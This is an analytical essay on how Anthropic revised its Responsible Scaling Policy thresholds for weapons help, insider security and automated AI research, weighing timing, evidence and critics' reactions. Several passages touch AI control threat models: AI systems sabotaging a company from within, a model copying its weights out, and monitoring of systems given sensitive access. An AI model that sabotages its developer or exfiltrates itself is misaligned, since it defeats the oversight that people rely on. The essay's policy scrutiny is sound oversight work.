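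Even so, Anthropic's thresholds don't fully cover a working scientist who wants to make a known weapon. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background and the other concerns novel weapons, so a model that helped her but not amateurs would reach neither. This gap matters little at present, because Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help amateurs, and its filters screen requests by topic, regardless of the user's qualifications. It would matter more for a developer whose models were just good enough to help scientists, a case that OpenAI's old Medium level covered.

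### How well anyone can test the new threshold

A more precise definition is an improvement only if the tests are precise enough to apply it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the specialists. But it finds that this conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the central evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

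The review also questions whether one of the automated tests compared the model fairly with humans. Human participants could spend two to three hours on a computational biology task. The model got two hours of computing time and a limited budget for text, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when given more time, so the test may have understated what a determined team could do with this model. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing scores at several budgets.

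The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other dangers. Judgements about whether a model thinks like a world-leading specialist are subjective, and the company making them has an interest in the answer. The new threshold would be considerably more convincing if a few more specialists, chosen by someone other than Anthropic and free to publish their disagreement, reviewed those judgements.

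## Changing a threshold as models approach it

Developers often change a threshold just as their models come close to it. Such changes need a timing test, which measures how close the developer's best model was to triggering a duty when the developer changed that duty. If the model was close and the change made the duty lighter or harder to trigger, the developer should offer better evidence than the same change would have needed two years earlier.

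A developer gains little from loosening a rule while no model can reach the threshold, but doing so shortly before a launch can save months of work. A late change can still be made in good faith, because people often find the flaws in a threshold only when they try to apply it. By the summer of 2026, for example, someone at Anthropic had to decide whether AI was "accelerating" research if overall progress stayed level, a question nobody there had to settle in 2024.

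The timing of a change can't by itself show bad faith. Outsiders should also look at whether anyone had complained about the old wording before the developer came under pressure to change it, and whether the developer's late changes ever make a rule stricter. A developer acting in good faith can also apply the old rule to the current model one last time. An evidence grade of 3 is enough for loosening a threshold that models are far from reaching. If a model is about to reach the threshold, outsiders should expect a 4, such as results under both the old and the new wording.

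### Insiders and the security standard

Until May 2025, Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 security standard would cover the risk from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Among employees, the revised standard therefore covers only those with neither kind of access. An engineer with routine access, no government ties and no hacking skill apparently fell under the standard on 13 May but not on 14 May.

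On 14 May, Anthropic wrote that all its models still needed only the lower ASL-2 protections. It deployed its first models with the new biological weapons filters by the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company therefore relaxed the standard at most 17 days before having to meet it.

If Anthropic failed to meet the security standard and could find no adequate interim measures, version 2.2 required it to delete the model's weights and to pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the standard. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to take these steps. Outsiders don't know whether it would have failed the old standard, but it clearly stood to gain from an easier one.

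Anthropic justified the change with a separate argument for each of the two thresholds that required the standard. For the weapons threshold, it argued that large numbers of users are more likely to get a model without safeguards through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees who could steal one don't change the risk much.

The argument's weak point is its inference that few thieves means little risk. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone who can run the model a version without safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the same policy that its safeguard tests might be impossible to pass if the weights were released, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily.

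Anthropic compared only the likelihoods of a jailbreak and a theft, but the two also differ in how long they leave a model open to misuse. Anthropic can close a jailbreak once it finds it, but it can't recall stolen weights. As an invented example, suppose that in a given year a universal jailbreak has a 20 percent chance of appearing and stays open for a week, while a theft that ends in publication has a 1 percent chance and leaves the model available for the next 52 weeks. The jailbreak then adds 0.2 weeks of expected exposure and the theft adds 0.52, even though the jailbreak is twenty times as likely.

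The argument works better for thieves who don't publish the model they steal. An employee who sells a model to a competitor or a state doesn't give thousands of amateurs access to it. But the old standard already excluded the most capable agents of states. The change also excluded, among others, people acting on their own out of anger or conviction, who seem the most likely to publish a stolen model.

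Anthropic's standard still covered attacks by criminal hackers and corporate spies, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop an authorised employee from copying the weights will also struggle to stop a criminal who is logged in as that employee.

The Next Web reported that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its biological weapons filters. Contractors are not the large anonymous group in Anthropic's threat model, but the episode shows that many people can reach an unguarded model without a jailbreak or theft.

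The second part of the argument concerns automated research. Anthropic wrote that the danger there is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights. This is plausible, but if theft plays such a small part, it is unclear why this threshold required a standard against theft at all. One possible answer is that the same controls would stop a model from copying itself out of the company.

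In Anthropic's favour, the old promise to cover "most insider risk" was vague, and a line based on access is easier to audit. The company also published its reasons on the day of the change. But its note scores a 3 on the evidence grade and fails the timing test. To score a 4, it would have needed, at a minimum, the number of employees on each side of the new line and an outside auditor's view of what meeting the old standard would have taken. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its website, but outsiders can't judge that description without knowing how many people have access to the weights.

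### The automated research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 because AI that speeds up AI research could produce advances faster than anyone could assess them.

| Version | Main tests | Pace of progress compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Automating entry-level research or dramatically speeding up progress, in one threshold | |
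| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | The same two tests, as separate thresholds | The average for 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress in one | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April to May 2026) | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | The pace expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same | That pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI |

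Doubling the rate of progress in effective compute squares its yearly growth factor, because gains multiply from year to year. Suppose that in one year computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate fits those two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 81-fold, not 18-fold.

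In versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic based the threshold on estimates of real progress. It multiplied a 4.2-fold yearly growth in computing power by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training, which gives about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress at that rate, compressed into one, would be 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If it had been 2, the threshold would have been about 550-fold, and if it had been 4, about 2,200-fold.

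### The lower threshold becomes hard to rule out

The lower of the two thresholds in version 2.1 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. The company planned to rule this out with an easier test of whether a model could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, since a model that couldn't do them couldn't replace a researcher. Once a model can do those tasks, the test can't show that it is below the threshold, and someone has to judge how much more an entry-level researcher's job involves.

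On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research. It added that ruling this out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect two weeks later, no longer included the threshold.

Anthropic gained little from this change, although the timing looks bad. Crossing the threshold would have required the ASL-3 security standard, which the company had already adopted for its strongest models, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on sabotage risk for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. It was therefore doing much of what the threshold required without conceding that a model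 had crossed it. It had also described the difficulty in two system cards before it changed the rule.

The third version of the policy keeps part of the old duty in a new form. It has a category for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, and Anthropic commits to assessing these systems' capacity for sabotage in its Risk Reports. This is arguably a better trigger, because a model can do harm from inside a company without resembling a junior employee.

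In its February 2026 Risk Report, one of the assessments that replaced the threshold, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

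### Version 3.1: doubling what?

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the remaining threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) interprets this as doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

The threshold is far harder to reach under that reading, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from computing power as well as researchers' ideas, so ideas would have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding ideas, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in ideas. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates that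 doubling the pace would take 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times once the easiest ideas are used up.

On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make them find ideas only about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by about a quarter. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that AI multiplied their output by about 12. If the threshold had been about productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it long before then.

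Even so, the company's choice was reasonable. "Two years of AI progress in one" most naturally refers to progress, and the danger is that AI will improve faster than people can respond. The more important change in version 3.1 was to the comparison. Version 3.0 used the historical pace from 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.1 used the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that second pace, so the company has to estimate it. The change could make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on whether progress without AI would now be slower or faster than it was from 2018 to 2024.

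### Version 3.4: when progress stays level

The new comparison raised the question of how to treat AI that only keeps progress from slowing, which Anthropic settled in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Suppose that progress has been running at 9-fold a year, but new ideas are getting harder to find. Without AI's help the pace would have fallen to 3-fold a year, but with AI it stays at 9-fold. Two years at 3-fold would give 9-fold progress, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, even though progress is no faster than before.

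This would have met the test for the pace of progress under version 3.1, but it doesn't under version 3.4 because Anthropic now also requires the pace to be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In this example, that means 81-fold.

The table applies both versions to four invented cases. In each case, the fastest sustained pace in the past was 9-fold a year, and the difference AI makes is assumed to come from automated research.

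| Yearly gain without AI's help | Yearly gain with AI's help | Pace test in version 3.1 | Pace test in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | Met | Not met |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | Met | Not met |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Met | Met |
| 27-fold | 81-fold | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic argued in its log that if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, there may be good reason to expect that trend to continue, because other causes of slowdown could keep offsetting the speed-up from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate, rather than progress at a constant pace.

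This is a fair argument for the first row of the table, but it doesn't cover the second. There, progress has sped up from 9-fold to 27-fold a year, which is one and a half times the old rate, and AI caused all of the increase. Version 3.4 excludes this case too, and the log entry contains no reason for the exclusion.

Even in the first row, a steady pace of progress may be less reassuring than it looks. If the pace has held steady because AI's contribution is replacing that of other sources, it could rise sharply once there is little left to replace, since AI's contribution can keep growing after the others have fallen to zero. Anthropic can answer that its threshold also covers a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed, though that depends on the company forecasting the rise in time.

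A smaller edit also tightened the test. Version 3.1 required a trend that "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires one that "seems likely to lead" to it. Together, these edits can only have made the threshold harder to reach, because any situation that meets the pace test in version 3.4 would also have met the one in version 3.1, but not the other way round.

### The week before the assessment

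Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes its models as of 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect. The company concluded in the public version of the report that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

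METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. The old wording, in version 3.1, was easier to meet, so the models must have been at least as likely to have crossed the threshold under that version.

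The case that version 3.4 excluded, in which AI keeps up a pace that would otherwise have dropped, also looks a good deal like Anthropic's own. Zinner recounts that the company was fairly confident that its progress had first sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but believed that AI had since been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". If the faster progress of 2025 counts as progress without significant help from AI and lasted for three generations of models, it also raises the pace that Anthropic would have to double to reach the threshold.

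Version 3.4 does badly on timing. Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach a week before the date of its assessment, when its central estimate was close to the threshold, and the change fitted its own circumstances. Its argument still scores a 3 because anyone can work through it, as shown in the table above. For a 4, Anthropic would have needed to publish its estimates under both wordings, with enough of the data for an outsider to check them.

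The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters less than it seems, because nobody can measure the pace that precisely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier rate was 9-fold a year, that range runs from about 17-fold to 729-fold a year, while a factor of 1.97 gives 76-fold and a factor of 2 gives 81-fold. Given this uncertainty, whether a company has crossed the line depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise, but in version 3.4 the test is whether Anthropic determines that its models have crossed.

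### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI.

By then, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

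Three days later, METR, which had seen extensive private data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders couldn't check this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company explained that the material could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help anyone trying to do so.

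Anthropic announced on 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met the threshold. As Zinner quotes the filing, Anthropic made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not relied on its observations of current models.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, which Zinner also quotes, the company wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

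The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, which Anthropic thought was nowhere near replacing its research staff, and the filing is about the company's overall pace. But someone who read only the card would have got the wrong impression, because the second way of meeting the threshold depends on how fast a series of models improves rather than on any single model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his discussion of this part of the card with the complaint that readers were being "gaslit".

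Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow safety frameworks would not normally check a securities filing for news that a company has reached one of its main safety thresholds. One advantage of disclosing it there is that investors can bring legal claims against the company if the filing is misleading.

Anthropic was sensible to use the "expect" part of the threshold. Benchmarks lag behind the research that produces new models, so a company that waited for them to show a doubling would act too late. But a determination based on forecasts is hard for others to assess, and the filing would get a 2 as an explanation. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or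 when.

The determination is also evidence that Anthropic didn't raise the threshold in version 3.4 purely to avoid reaching it, since the company declared the threshold met four months later, based only on expectations and while selling shares. The revision may still have delayed the declaration. By November, reaching the threshold also required less of Anthropic than it once had. Version 2.2 called for at least enough security to resist theft by states, but since the February rewrite Anthropic has committed only to its own plans, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development.

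### Seriously but not literally

thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in his review of the August Risk Report that he now takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If a model stays technically below a threshold but is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch, he expects the developer to act as though it had crossed.

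He accepts that thresholds can sometimes be loosened, because he argues that developers who could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks the bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event should be much higher than it is, and that developers should sometimes honour a rule they have come to think is silly, even when doing so really hurts them. People in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't count, and a commitment made in advance is supposed to protect against that. He found the new wording on automated research harder to parse but acceptable, and was more worried about the weapons threshold that Anthropic had rewritten in May.

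His description fits the record fairly well. Anthropic wrote sabotage reports before it was required to, declared a threshold met based on expectations alone, and narrowed a security standard just before that standard applied. Outsiders can accept this approach while they trust the company's judgement, as thezvi mostly does. It is much less useful to anyone who wants to know in advance what a developer will do, or to hold it to its commitments afterwards.

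The best defence of late changes is that leaving the text ambiguous may be worse. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, and would try to clarify the text in the next update. If the company had left the question of level progress open in July, one of those two people might have answered it privately. Publishing the answer before the assessment was better because it gave outsiders new wording to criticise.

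A developer can clarify an ambiguous threshold without applying the more lenient reading to the models it is currently assessing. Anthropic could have published the new wording on 8 July but still judged its July models by the old wording, and applied the revised threshold from the following Risk Report. If those models had met the old threshold only on a technicality, the company could have explained why it thought the danger was small. METR, which had access to the private evidence, agreed that the danger was small.

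## Anthropic's complete rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic changed too much in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy for a list of edits to be useful, and its short log entry refers readers to an announcement for the reasons. Readers can still judge the rewrite as an argument by writing out the steps that lead from the old policy to the new one, looking for the evidence behind each step, and checking which changes the argument explains. Any changes it doesn't explain need separate reasons.

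### The announcement and the personal post

In the announcement, Anthropic compared its hopes for the 2023 policy with the results. The policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, such as filters against questions about biological weapons, and other companies had adopted similar policies. But Anthropic had also hoped that models reaching its thresholds would persuade companies and governments to act, and that governments would then help with safeguards too difficult for one company. It conceded that this had mostly not happened.

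Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a much longer post the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, making clear that he spoke for himself. He wrote that under the old policy, many departments had cooperated to make the models resistant to jailbreaks, because that goal was difficult but achievable. The safeguards for the next level seemed so far out of reach that nobody felt the same urgency about them. Employees also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against colleagues with authorised access to the weights, a question Anthropic settled in version 2.2.

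Karnofsky's most important addition is about incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop developing models if it found that one had crossed a higher threshold. He wrote that this created enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure. Anthropic's announcement did not mention this pressure.

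A personal post like this is good evidence of what the main drafter saw and wanted. It is most credible where he admits something awkward for his employer, such as Anthropic's responsibility for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. It is much weaker evidence of why the board approved the rewrite, and nobody can hold Anthropic to it. It therefore shouldn't raise the evidence grade of the official explanation, though a careful reader would record it alongside.

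The two accounts also give different main reasons for the rewrite. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that the new approach was "driven by a collective action problem". Karnofsky wrote that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He doesn't see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

This disagreement affects whether outsiders should expect Anthropic to restore its old promises once its rivals make similar ones. They should if the problem is coordination, but not if the old promises were badly designed. Anthropic is answerable only for the official account, so that is the one outsiders should test.

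### The collective action argument

The official argument has four steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer paused to add safeguards and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
3. A promise to pause alone could therefore make the world less safe.
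4. So a company should promise only what it can do regardless of its rivals, and recommend the rest to the whole industry.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation in step 2 had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy already covered this situation. As GovAI points out, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate. The first three steps justify an exception like this, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to replace the promise itself.

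Before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, with an exception that let it lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky's point about incentives helps explain why the old exception wasn't enough. If a finding of danger would force Anthropic either to pause or to invoke the exception publicly, its staff would be under pressure not to make that finding. This is arguably the best reason for the rewrite, but Anthropic left it out of the official explanation.

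An appendix keeps part of the old promise to pause. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it offers little protection in a close race.

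### Facts and values

Anthropic's case rests on four factual claims, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Claim | Evidence Anthropic cited | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds proved ambiguous | Models pass most quick biology tests, but a laboratory trial gave unclear results | No test scores in the announcement | 3 |
| Governments moved slowly | A focus on competitiveness, and little federal interest in safety | Several governments did pass rules | 3 |
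| The highest security is out of one company's reach | A RAND report on protecting model weights | The report's quoted verdict is about a higher level than the one Anthropic gave up | 3 |
| A lone pause would put the least careful in front | None | No estimate of the effect | 2 |

Anthropic called the problem with thresholds a "zone of ambiguity". Its quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials might settle the matter, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same. This convincingly explains why thresholds failed to create a consensus, but it is a less convincing reason for weaker promises, since uncertainty about a danger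 can also justify more caution.

Anthropic partly qualified the claim about governments. It counted the laws in California and New York and the EU's code among its successes, because they require developers to publish safety frameworks. But no government was willing to make every developer adopt the most expensive safeguards. That could change. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, and if a law forced all leading developers to slow down together, much of the case for the rewrite would disappear.

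The RAND report concerns theft of a model's weights. Its Security Level 5 means protection against top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND judged this "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. But the standard Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations is roughly Level 4, as GovAI notes, and the quotation doesn't show that Level 4 is out of reach. Karnofsky argued that even resisting state-backed thieves within about two years would require a pause or something close to it. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made a better case by listing the Level 4 measures it couldn't put in place and what each would cost.

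The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is the most important to Anthropic's argument and the least supported. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic's models pose a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and all other developers' models together pose a 4 percent risk, a pause by Anthropic would remove the 1 percent. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from the others by more than 1 percentage point, for instance because they lost access to Anthropic's research or faced less pressure to be careful. Anthropic published no estimate of this effect.

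In a section of the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes the benefits of its position among the leading developers. It lists the methods it has published against jailbreaks, its research on how models deceive people, its support for SB 53 and its discounts of 70 to 75 percent for non-profit organisations. The published methods could well make other companies' models safer, but the discounts can't. Anthropic doesn't weigh these benefits against the possibility that its own progress leads rivals to develop models faster.

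Someone could accept all four claims and still reject the rewrite. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. It now gives priority to the total risk to the world, and asks whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Some people think a company must not build something that might cause a catastrophe, even if a more reckless company would otherwise build it. Others think only the outcome matters. People also disagree about how much a company should sacrifice to keep a promise it has come to regret. Better tests and more reports won't resolve these disagreements, so it helps to keep them separate from disagreements about facts.

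### What changed in the threat models

Version 3.0 has four threat models, each with a plan for Anthropic and a more demanding recommendation for the industry.

| Threat model | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
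| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Even well-resourced groups are unlikely to jailbreak or steal a model |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on their abilities, monitoring and the level of risk | The systems won't make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed Risk Reports | Neither states nor insiders can misuse the models, and the models won't cause a catastrophe by themselves |

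The recommendations define some attackers more broadly than the commitments ever did. For automated research, the recommended controls would restrict even a developer's most privileged technical staff and its chief executive. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own security standard nine months earlier. The list of attackers would also change if an effective safety regime bound all the leading developers, because they would no longer need to treat one another as potential thieves.

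The collective action argument explains why these stricter standards became recommendations, but not why Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons, the 2023 baseline for basic weapons, or the passage on cyber operations. Testing a model for these dangers is far less of a burden than a pause, and a company can do it whatever its rivals do. The grade of 3 for the whole rewrite therefore shouldn't extend to these deletions.

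Some possible reasons appear in the February Risk Report, where Anthropic gives its criteria for choosing threat models. It looks for dangers that are both severe and highly likely, and in which AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It also considers how hard a danger is to detect early, and whether work on it would help with other dangers.

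In the appendix that sets out these criteria, Anthropic doesn't apply them to cyberattacks, which it mentions only as a subject that its threat intelligence team studies. It may have thought that past cyberattacks did too little damage to qualify, since few have killed anyone. But novel biological weapons have no record of mass killing either, so they must qualify through the exception for dangers that AI could change, and cyberattacks might too.

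Anthropic's later conduct makes the omission look stranger. According to chief executive Dario Amodei, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February, the month of the rewrite, but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. The company delayed a major product for about four months because of a danger its new policy didn't list. The delay suggests good judgement, but it also means the list of threat models is a poor guide to what Anthropic will hold back.

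In the rewrite, Anthropic also stopped defining safety levels in advance. It still uses the ASL labels for protections it has in place, but for future models it describes the kind of argument a developer should make, because it found lists of controls too rigid. The old policy had never clearly defined ASL-4, which limited how much detail the rewrite removed.

Outsiders can check controls more easily than arguments. Anthropic's planned ASL-3 measures, for example, included a rule that more than one person must authorise access to model weights, and an auditor can check whether that rule exists. Whether an argument for safety is "strong" depends on who judges it. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in the new policy and suggested that third parties, probably under government regulation, should decide which arguments are good enough.

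### Reactions to the rewrite

GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but became more positive on closer study. It worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead would cause much less alarm. GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new forms of disclosure. However, it noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, and it had doubted that the company would ever pause.

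In its most useful criticism, GovAI accepts the collective action argument and asks why Anthropic didn't follow it further. If only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it. Anthropic could also have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. These would be a small burden, and the collective action argument is no reason to leave them out.

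Other critics objected to the broken promise itself. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The reader thought Anthropic should have said from the start that the policy was an internal document, published for transparency. This goes a little too far, because a revisable promise still has some force if revising it is slow and embarrassing, and Karnofsky had been pushing for this revision for a year. But the complaint is fair as a criticism of how Anthropic let people understand the old policy.

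thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word in practice. He still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. If so, the rewrite may have worsened the coordination problem that Anthropic gave as its reason. He also complained that the new text contains no hard commitments, only soft ones and aspirations. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic did commit to regular Risk Reports and to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, but it is close to the truth for the most dangerous future models.

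The argument returned in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced the list with Amodei's reply. One complaint was that Anthropic had abandoned its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Others concerned its in-house chip team, its $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

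Together, these complaints expose a gap in the official argument. The fear of leaving careless developers in the lead is a reason to keep up with them, but it doesn't obviously justify trying to get further ahead. Amodei answered that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. He called the spending ordinary business and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

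Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. They included Anthropic's strict biological filters and the delay to Mythos, which he thought had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices without a rule forcing it to, but it doesn't show that removing the rule was right.

The Mythos episode also bears on the claim about lone pauses. Anthropic delayed general release and stayed among the leading developers, so a company can hold back at least that much and remain competitive. But Anthropic could keep developing models during the delay, which a full pause would have prevented. Constantin adds that, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws by October. A delay can therefore give defenders time to prepare, but it can't stop others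 from developing the same capability for long.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has promised to wait, as an experiment, 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on AI capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quoted this promise from Amodei's November essay and called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remained once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six such waits would total only 84 days. The waiting period is consistent with the rewrite because Anthropic chose its length itself instead of promising in advance to stop for as long as safety required.

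### Risk Reports as a place for reasons

A Risk Report must cover Anthropic's threat models, its criteria for choosing them, the evidence about its AI models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. This makes the collective action argument harder to misuse, because Anthropic can't present a dangerous model as safe merely by comparing it with others.

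The reports also cover changes in practice. Anthropic must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in one report, generally in the next. These disclosures can be embarrassing. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered contractor chats and, as The Next Web reported, downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February. A change log or a comparison of policy texts would not have revealed the lapse, because the policy's wording hadn't caused it.

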